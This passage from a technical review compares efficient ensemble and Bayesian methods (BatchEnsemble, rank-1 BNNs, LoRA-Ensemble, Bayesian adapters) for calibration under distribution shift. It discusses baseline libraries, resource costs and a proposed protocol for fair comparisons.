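Much of the LoRA ensemble's calibration comes from LoRA rather than from averaging. On CIFAR-100, a single network with LoRA had an ECE of 0.014, a tenth of the fully fine-tuned network's, and averaging 16 members raised it to 0.035. The ensemble was underconfident, as Rahaman and Thiery's formula predicts when members are already well calibrated. Temperature scaling corrected this almost completely. On the skin lesions, where a single LoRA network was still overconfident, averaging more than halved the ECE. Mühlematter and colleagues suggest that training fewer weights limits overconfidence,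 and found that calibration can worsen again when the rank is too high.

The members of LoRA-Ensemble also disagreed more than those of the explicit ensemble on the skin lesions. Single networks of the two kinds are about equally accurate there, so a higher error rate doesn't explain the difference. The fully fine-tuned members stayed close to the pretrained weights, while the main directions added by different adapters were nearly orthogonal. This somewhat supports Seligmann and colleagues' explanation for their text ensembles, since fully fine-tuned members can stay close together on images too. Freezing the shared matrix may also matter, because training then doesn't have to find one matrix that suits all members. Training the shared weights together with the adapters made results worse on a large collection of species photographs.

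Mühlematter and colleagues report that LoRA-Ensemble stayed more accurate and better calibrated than the alternatives on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C as severity increased. When they showed house numbers to the CIFAR-100 models, LoRA-Ensemble had an AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.859 for a single LoRA network and 0.748 for the explicit ensemble. The skin-lesion test involves no shift. Its split was by image instead of by patient, so pictures of one lesion may appear in both the training and the test set.

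With 16 members, LoRA-Ensemble has about a fourteenth of the explicit ensemble's parameters and uses a ninth of the memory for prediction. Each member still needs its own pass through the network, so LoRA-Ensemble, like BatchEnsemble, requires about as much computation as an ordinary ensemble.

### Bayesian adapters

Just as a rank-1 BNN puts distributions on BatchEnsemble's factors, several methods put distributions on adapters. Laplace-LoRA, from Yang and colleagues (2024), fine-tunes an adapter in the usual way and then fits a Gaussian around the result. If $\hat\theta$ are the trained adapter weights and $H$ is the curvature of the loss at that point,

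$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, H^{-1}).$$

A weight gets a standard deviation of 0.1 in a direction where the curvature is 100, and 0.5 where the curvature is 4 and the loss rises more slowly. BLoB (Wang et al., 2024) learns the means and covariances during fine-tuning, which is closer to how a rank-1 BNN trains.

Mühlematter and colleagues compared LoRA-Ensemble with Laplace-LoRA on film reviews, using a BERT model. Laplace-LoRA had a slightly lower ECE, but LoRA-Ensemble had better accuracy, NLL and Brier scores and made predictions more than ten times as fast.

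*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tested whether fitting the distribution during training or afterward affects results under shift. It trained language models on school science questions from OpenBookQA, then tested them on other science questions (a small shift) and on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health (a large one). The Laplace approximation, which is fitted after training, had the best ECE on OpenBookQA and under the small shift. The paper's new method, which learns its distribution during training, had the best ECE on three of the four distant subjects and the best NLL on six of the seven test sets. Its ECE on those three subjects was still between 0.11 and 0.17, so neither method made the models well calibrated on them.

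The crossover resembles the one between temperature scaling and deep ensembles in the 2019 benchmark. Laplace approximations and temperature scaling both correct a finished network, and both are fitted on data from before the shift. But this resemblance doesn't show how Bayesian adapters compare with temperature scaling. That comparison matters given the results for single LoRA networks, because a more complicated method has less to correct when the adapter is already well calibrated.

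*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reduces the number of random quantities further. An adapter of rank $r$ is a sum of $r$ outer products, and the method, DALorRA, treats as uncertain which of them should be active:

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \gamma_i\, b_i a_i^\top, \qquad \gamma_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

With a rank of 8, eight switches give 256 possible versions of a layer with almost no overhead. The paper reports better results than applying dropout to the same components, but the variety is limited because all versions use the same eight outer products.

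### Tabular data

Multiplicative factors are most naturally suited to small networks for tabular data, which usually train from scratch. Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko introduced TabM in 2024, a set of fully connected networks, 32 by default, that train in parallel and share their weight matrices as in BatchEnsemble. The first layer's factors start with random signs, and the rest start at 1. The members are individually weak and tend to overfit, but their average predicts well. TabM is known for this predictive performance rather than for results on calibration tests.

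Bayesian versions have been less reliable on tabular data. Seligmann and colleagues tested the rank-1 BNN on two small regression datasets. On one, about the energy efficiency of buildings, its log-likelihood on ordinary test data was −1.0, much better than a single network's −1.7. When they removed a range of values from the training data and tested on that range, its log-likelihood fell to −72, compared with −7.7 for the single network and −4.4 for the deep ensemble. The average varied enormously between splits, so a few very confident errors probably account for most of the drop. Plain variational inference failed in the same way.

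### Do pretrained models start out better calibrated?

How much an ensemble improves calibration depends on how much miscalibration is left to remove. On their eight tasks with natural shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues compared classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. The foundation models included CLIP, DINOv2 and, for the medical tasks, BioMedCLIP.

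The fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction followed. They also compared well with from-scratch networks given one of the strongest corrections, fitted with the texture photographs. The advantage was clearest in the Brier score, which partly reflects higher accuracy, but it also appeared in the ECE. A separate experiment on model size indicated that the advantage came from pretraining and not from the larger networks. Correcting the fine-tuned classifiers after training still helped, and temperature scaling fitted with the texture photographs gave the best average of shifted and unshifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

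Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee good calibration. The FMoW networks of Seligmann and colleagues started from ImageNet weights and were still overconfident by 35 points, and Lehmann and colleagues' pretrained satellite encoders were badly overconfident under cloud. The fine-tuning method matters too. On CIFAR-100, ECE differed tenfold between full fine-tuning and LoRA.

In experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, ensembles of three fine-tuned classifiers had a lower ECE and Brier score under shift than their members. The best results overall came from fine-tuning foundation models, scaling each classifier's temperature and then averaging. The fine-tuned classifiers started with much smaller errors than networks trained from scratch, so ensembling had less room to reduce them in absolute terms.

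Ensembling helped here but not with DistilBERT, possibly because most of these ensembles combined networks with different pretraining. Roschewitz and colleagues drew each ensemble's three classifiers at random from a pool built on four or five foundation models, whereas the DistilBERT members all shared one checkpoint. A rank-1 ensemble can't gain diversity by combining foundation models, because its members share a single matrix in each layer.

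## Why are these methods used as baselines, and what makes a comparison fair?

BatchEnsemble and rank-1 BNNs became baselines soon after their publication in 2020, years before other researchers reported near-identical ensemble members and weak results after fine-tuning. This was mostly because of a library of ready-made experiments from Google and several universities. *Uncertainty Baselines* (Nado, Band and colleagues, 2021) presented the library as a common starting point for new methods.

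### The Uncertainty Baselines library

A new method can look better than its competitors only because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Nado and Tran (2021), in *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, note that simple, well-tuned methods often outperform more sophisticated ones when researchers re-examine them. Their library therefore supplies a complete script for each pairing of method and task, with default settings meant to reproduce the method's best performance. In 2021 it contained 83 baselines, covering 19 methods and nine tasks. Besides CIFAR and ImageNet, the tasks included detecting toxic Wikipedia comments, sorting requests to a dialogue system and recognising diabetic eye disease in photographs. The library also replaced the code of Ovadia and colleagues, who no longer maintain their 2019 benchmark.

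For CIFAR and ImageNet, the library offers BatchEnsemble and the Gaussian and Cauchy rank-1 BNNs, along with Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and several newer methods. For the dialogue requests and the eye photographs, the 2021 list includes none of the three rank-1 methods. The CIFAR and ImageNet lists lack temperature scaling, although the 2019 benchmark included it. Anyone who takes the baselines for an image experiment straight from the library will therefore leave out temperature scaling, as the original rank-1 papers did.

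Wen, Dusenberry, Jerfel and Tran, who developed the rank-1 methods, are also among the library's authors, so the methods' inclusion isn't an independent endorsement. Their involvement makes the code more likely to be faithful, but it is little evidence of how well the methods work. The 2021 paper also doesn't give a score for either method. It plots the accuracy and ECE of eight baselines on ImageNet and three shifted versions of it, but Nado and colleagues deliberately left out the legend so that readers would not rank the methods. They refer readers to the leaderboards in the repository instead.

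The tuning also varies by task. For the eye photographs, Nado and colleagues ran two rounds of 50 trials and chose the final settings by performance on validation data. In October 2021, this was the only task for which Nado and Tran could offer complete tuning results and trained networks. For CIFAR and ImageNet, the library relies on each method's own paper for the tuning details, so the methods may have had quite different amounts of tuning.

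It is unclear how actively anyone still maintains the library. Ecosyste.ms' directory entry, *Uncertainty Baselines*, dates the last code change to 29 April 2025 and lists no stable release. It also shows that the project had 122 open issues at that time and was not archived. OpenTrain AI's directory entry, also titled *Uncertainty Baselines*, dates the last change to 2 February 2026. Neither date shows that anyone still tests the rank-1 code. The documentation lists 17 papers that used the library, the newest of which is *Plex*, from 2022.

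### Other libraries

A library's default settings can affect results. For their 2026 experiments, Zamyatin and colleagues used TorchUncertainty's defaults for BatchEnsemble, which draw the starting factors from a normal distribution. They attribute this initialization to the original implementation, although the 2020 BatchEnsemble paper describes random signs. The choice strongly affects how much the members disagree, so two papers can both report results for "BatchEnsemble" using networks that behave quite differently.

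The *Theory Guide* in the documentation for Lightning UQ Box, another library, compares which methods nine libraries and reviews cover, Lightning UQ Box among them. Ensembles appear in all nine, Monte Carlo dropout in eight, ordinary variational BNNs in five, and the rank-1 BNN in one.

### How standard are they?

A rank-1 method is a useful baseline because it has almost the same number of parameters as a single network, so a larger model can't explain its gains. It also needs more resources than a single network but fewer than a deep ensemble. A new method in that range should be compared with a baseline that needs similar resources, because outperforming a single network is too easy a test, and the new method may be acceptable even if it does worse than a deep ensemble.

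But few researchers seem to use the rank-1 BNN. Earlier sections described five comparisons from 2025 and 2026: the ResNet-18 test by Zamyatin and colleagues, *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, the joint-calibration study, the natural-shift study by Roschewitz and colleagues, and the satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues. None includes a rank-1 BNN, while all five include some kind of ensemble with separately trained members, three include BatchEnsemble, and three include temperature scaling. Five papers are far too few to estimate a rate, but two of them are specifically about BatchEnsemble, where one would most expect to find the rank-1 BNN, its Bayesian relative.

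Deep ensembles are a much more standard baseline than rank-1 BNNs. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls them a canonical baseline and the empirical state of the art for large models. BatchEnsemble is a common choice for an ensemble that uses fewer resources. Rank-1 BNNs had good early results but are only occasionally used as a baseline.

### Parameters, memory and time

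The rank-1 methods are efficient in their use of some resources but not others. The table gives approximate resource use relative to a single network, for four members or components. The training column counts arithmetic, not elapsed time, and is calculated from the published training lengths and how each method divides its batches.

| Method | Parameters | Training arithmetic | Arithmetic per prediction |
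| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| single network, with or without temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, four passes | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble, split batches | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble, repeated batches | 1.0 to 1.1 | 4 | 4 |
| rank-1 BNN | 1.0 | 5 to 6 | 4 to 16 |
| deep ensemble | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The figure of 1.5 reflects the extra epochs Wen and colleagues used to make up for splitting the batches. Dusenberry and colleagues trained the rank-1 BNN for 250 epochs on CIFAR and 135 on ImageNet, compared with 200 and 90 for the single network. The figures for the rank-1 BNN assume that every epoch sends each image through all four components. If so, training it takes 25% more arithmetic on CIFAR and 50% more on ImageNet than training four separate networks for the usual number of epochs.

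The extra epochs don't necessarily favour the rank-1 BNN, because longer training can make an ordinary network more overconfident, as Mukhoti and colleagues observed. But the single network should be tuned over the same range of training lengths as the rank-1 BNN. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the rank-1 factors.

In the 2026 ResNet-18 test, BatchEnsemble with repeated batches took 61 minutes to train and evaluate on the validation and test sets, the deep ensemble took 75, and the dropout network took 18. Four runs of the single network, at 15 minutes each, would take 60 minutes, so BatchEnsemble probably saved some overhead but almost no arithmetic. With four processors, the deep ensemble's networks could also train in parallel and finish in roughly the time of one.

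Memory use depends on more than the parameter count. During training, a device also stores each layer's intermediate outputs for every row of the batch, so repeating the batch four times quadruples that storage. A deep ensemble can train its networks one at a time, so its peak memory can be as low as a single network's. The rank-1 methods save the most memory when all the members have to be in memory at once or fit on a small device. Wen and colleagues report a threefold reduction in memory with four members, somewhat less than the parameter count alone would suggest.

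Prediction time depends on how much of the hardware is idle, so the threefold speed-up that Wen and colleagues report for BatchEnsemble may disappear on a busy processor. The documentation copied by Ecosyste.ms defines prediction time as the time the processor is busy, excluding the computer that coordinates it because including it makes the measurements noisy. This definition suits a comparison between methods, but it omits part of the time a user waits. Zamyatin and colleagues report no prediction times, so we can't tell from their experiment whether BatchEnsemble kept its speed advantage.

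### Would one larger network do as well?

Instead of running several members, one could spend the same resources on a single larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that such a network can provide the same accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction $p$ by

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2,$$

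which is zero when one class has all the probability. For an ensemble with average prediction $\bar p$,

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} U(p_k) + \sum_c \text{Var}_k(p_{k,c}).$$

The variance on the right measures disagreement, much as the JSD does for entropy. If two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.34. Their average prediction has an uncertainty of 0.42, and the difference of 0.08 comes from disagreement.

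Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted data because more images left the individual members unsure. They tested ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Among images with equal average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same on shifted and unshifted data, so it added little as a separate warning sign of unfamiliar data. The ResNet-18 results fit this account, since the members' own entropy rose almost as steeply as their disagreement.

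The variance also equals the members' mean Brier score minus the ensemble's, if the Brier score is not divided by the number of classes. (The paper prints this difference with the wrong sign.) So the members' disagreement on an image is the expected gain from averaging their predictions. Abe and colleagues compared this gain with the gain from using a larger network. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s had about the same Brier score as one wider ResNet, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. The two also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76.

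Abe and colleagues then asked whether an ensemble does better under shift than its performance on clean data predicts. They plotted clean against shifted performance for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Ensembles fell on the same trends as single networks for error, NLL and Brier score. BatchEnsemble, dropout and MIMO didn't beat the trend either. Abe and colleagues did not test a rank-1 BNN.

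Their result for calibration is weaker. A network's ECE on clean data hardly predicted its ECE under shift, so they used the square root of a squared calibration error instead. On ImageNet, even this measure followed two trends, depending on the architecture. Their main figures cover fairly mild shifts between photograph collections, and the results for artificial corruptions are in an appendix.

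Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling a network's filters improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high shift. This doesn't refute the later argument by Abe and colleagues, which concerns a single network that already matches the ensemble on clean data. They acknowledge that such a network can be difficult to find, and they still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve performance. Their evidence is a good reason to include a larger network in every comparison, but it doesn't show that a larger network always takes fewer resources.

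### Replies to the challenge

Later theory partly supports Abe and colleagues. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) studies simplified networks with random features. Under a common Gaussian assumption, the variance between members behaves like the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, which many researchers treat as the ideal. Without that assumption, the variance behaves differently and closely matches the experiments.

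The Bayesian interpretation of ensembles is still disputed. Abe and colleagues conclude that members are not true samples from a posterior, because exact Bayesian inference, unlike an ensemble, produces extra variance on unfamiliar data. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that an ensemble averages exactly over a posterior if the prior is also learned from the data. This argument doesn't contradict the finding that a larger network can perform as well as an ensemble.

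*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) offers a more direct reply by comparing ensembles of different sizes at the same total training compute. The compute needed to train four members, each with $N$ parameters and $D$ words of text, could instead train a single model with $4N$ parameters on the same text, or one with $2N$ parameters on $2D$ words. The single model benefits from its larger size, and the ensemble from the variation among its members. Under the assumed scaling laws, the ensemble has lower loss once $N$ is large enough, although $N$ must be larger to beat the model that also gets more text. The proof requires the members to balance size and data in the most efficient way. Because it concerns the loss of language models rather than calibration under shift, the result weakens a general case for single networks but does not settle the question for image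 classifiers.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

Much of the uncertainty about rank-1 methods comes from missing baselines and unequal conditions, which a new experiment could avoid:

1. *Methods.* Train a single network, a larger single network, Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble, a rank-1 BNN and a deep ensemble with the same number of members. Add an ensemble of small independent networks whose total size equals one standard network, since this was a strong competitor in 2020. State how BatchEnsemble's factors start and whether its batches are split or repeated.
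2. *Temperature scaling.* Report every method with and without it, and fit each temperature on the same clean held-out images. For ensembles, scale the averaged prediction and, as a separate entry, the individual members, because the better order can change under shift. Scaling can matter more than ensemble size. In *JUCAL* (2026), which corrects two kinds of uncertainty together, five corrected members did better than 50 uncorrected ones on most datasets.
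3. *Budgets.* Make one comparison at equal parameter counts and another at equal training compute, and report peak memory and prediction time for both. Keep the hardware and the batch size fixed. The documentation of Uncertainty Baselines warns that changing the number of processor cores often changes the batch size and can alter the results considerably.
4. *Tuning.* Give every method the same number of trials, including trials of training length, and choose settings by NLL on clean validation data. Leave the shifted test sets untouched until all the settings are final.
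5. *Scores.* Report accuracy, NLL or the Brier score, and signed ECE beside the ordinary ECE. Give results for each severity from 0 to 5, because an average can hide the point at which one method overtakes another. Include at least one natural shift.
6. *Ensemble size.* Repeat the main comparison with more members. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, found that large ensembles of ordinary networks consistently beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on familiar data, while the Bayesian ones did better on unfamiliar data. A single ensemble size or a single test set would have missed part of this.
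7. *Disagreement.* Report total entropy and JSD, as Zamyatin and colleagues recommend, and how often members predict different classes.
8. *Seeds.* Repeat the whole procedure with at least five random seeds, and preferably ten, and publish the spread as well as the mean.

For a rank-1 BNN, the disagreement measure needs one more step, because noise within a component also makes predictions differ. Draw several samples from each component and average them to get one prediction $\bar p_k$ per component. The total disagreement then splits exactly into

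$$\text{JSD}_{\text{all samples}} = \text{JSD}(\bar p_1, \dots, \bar p_K) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{JSD}_{\text{within } k}.$$

If the first term on the right is close to zero, the components have learned nearly the same solution, and a single component with more samples would do about as well. This check requires enough samples from each component, since averaging only a few leaves some sampling noise in the first term.

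The number of seeds matters because the differences between good methods are small. If $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, the standard 95% confidence interval extends $1.24s$ to each side of the mean with five runs and $0.72s$ with ten. The runs also have to be independent. Abe and colleagues trained five networks per architecture and formed five ensembles by leaving out one network at a time, so any two ensembles share three of their four members. This requires much less training, but the spread between these ensembles understates how much the results would vary if each ensemble used new networks.
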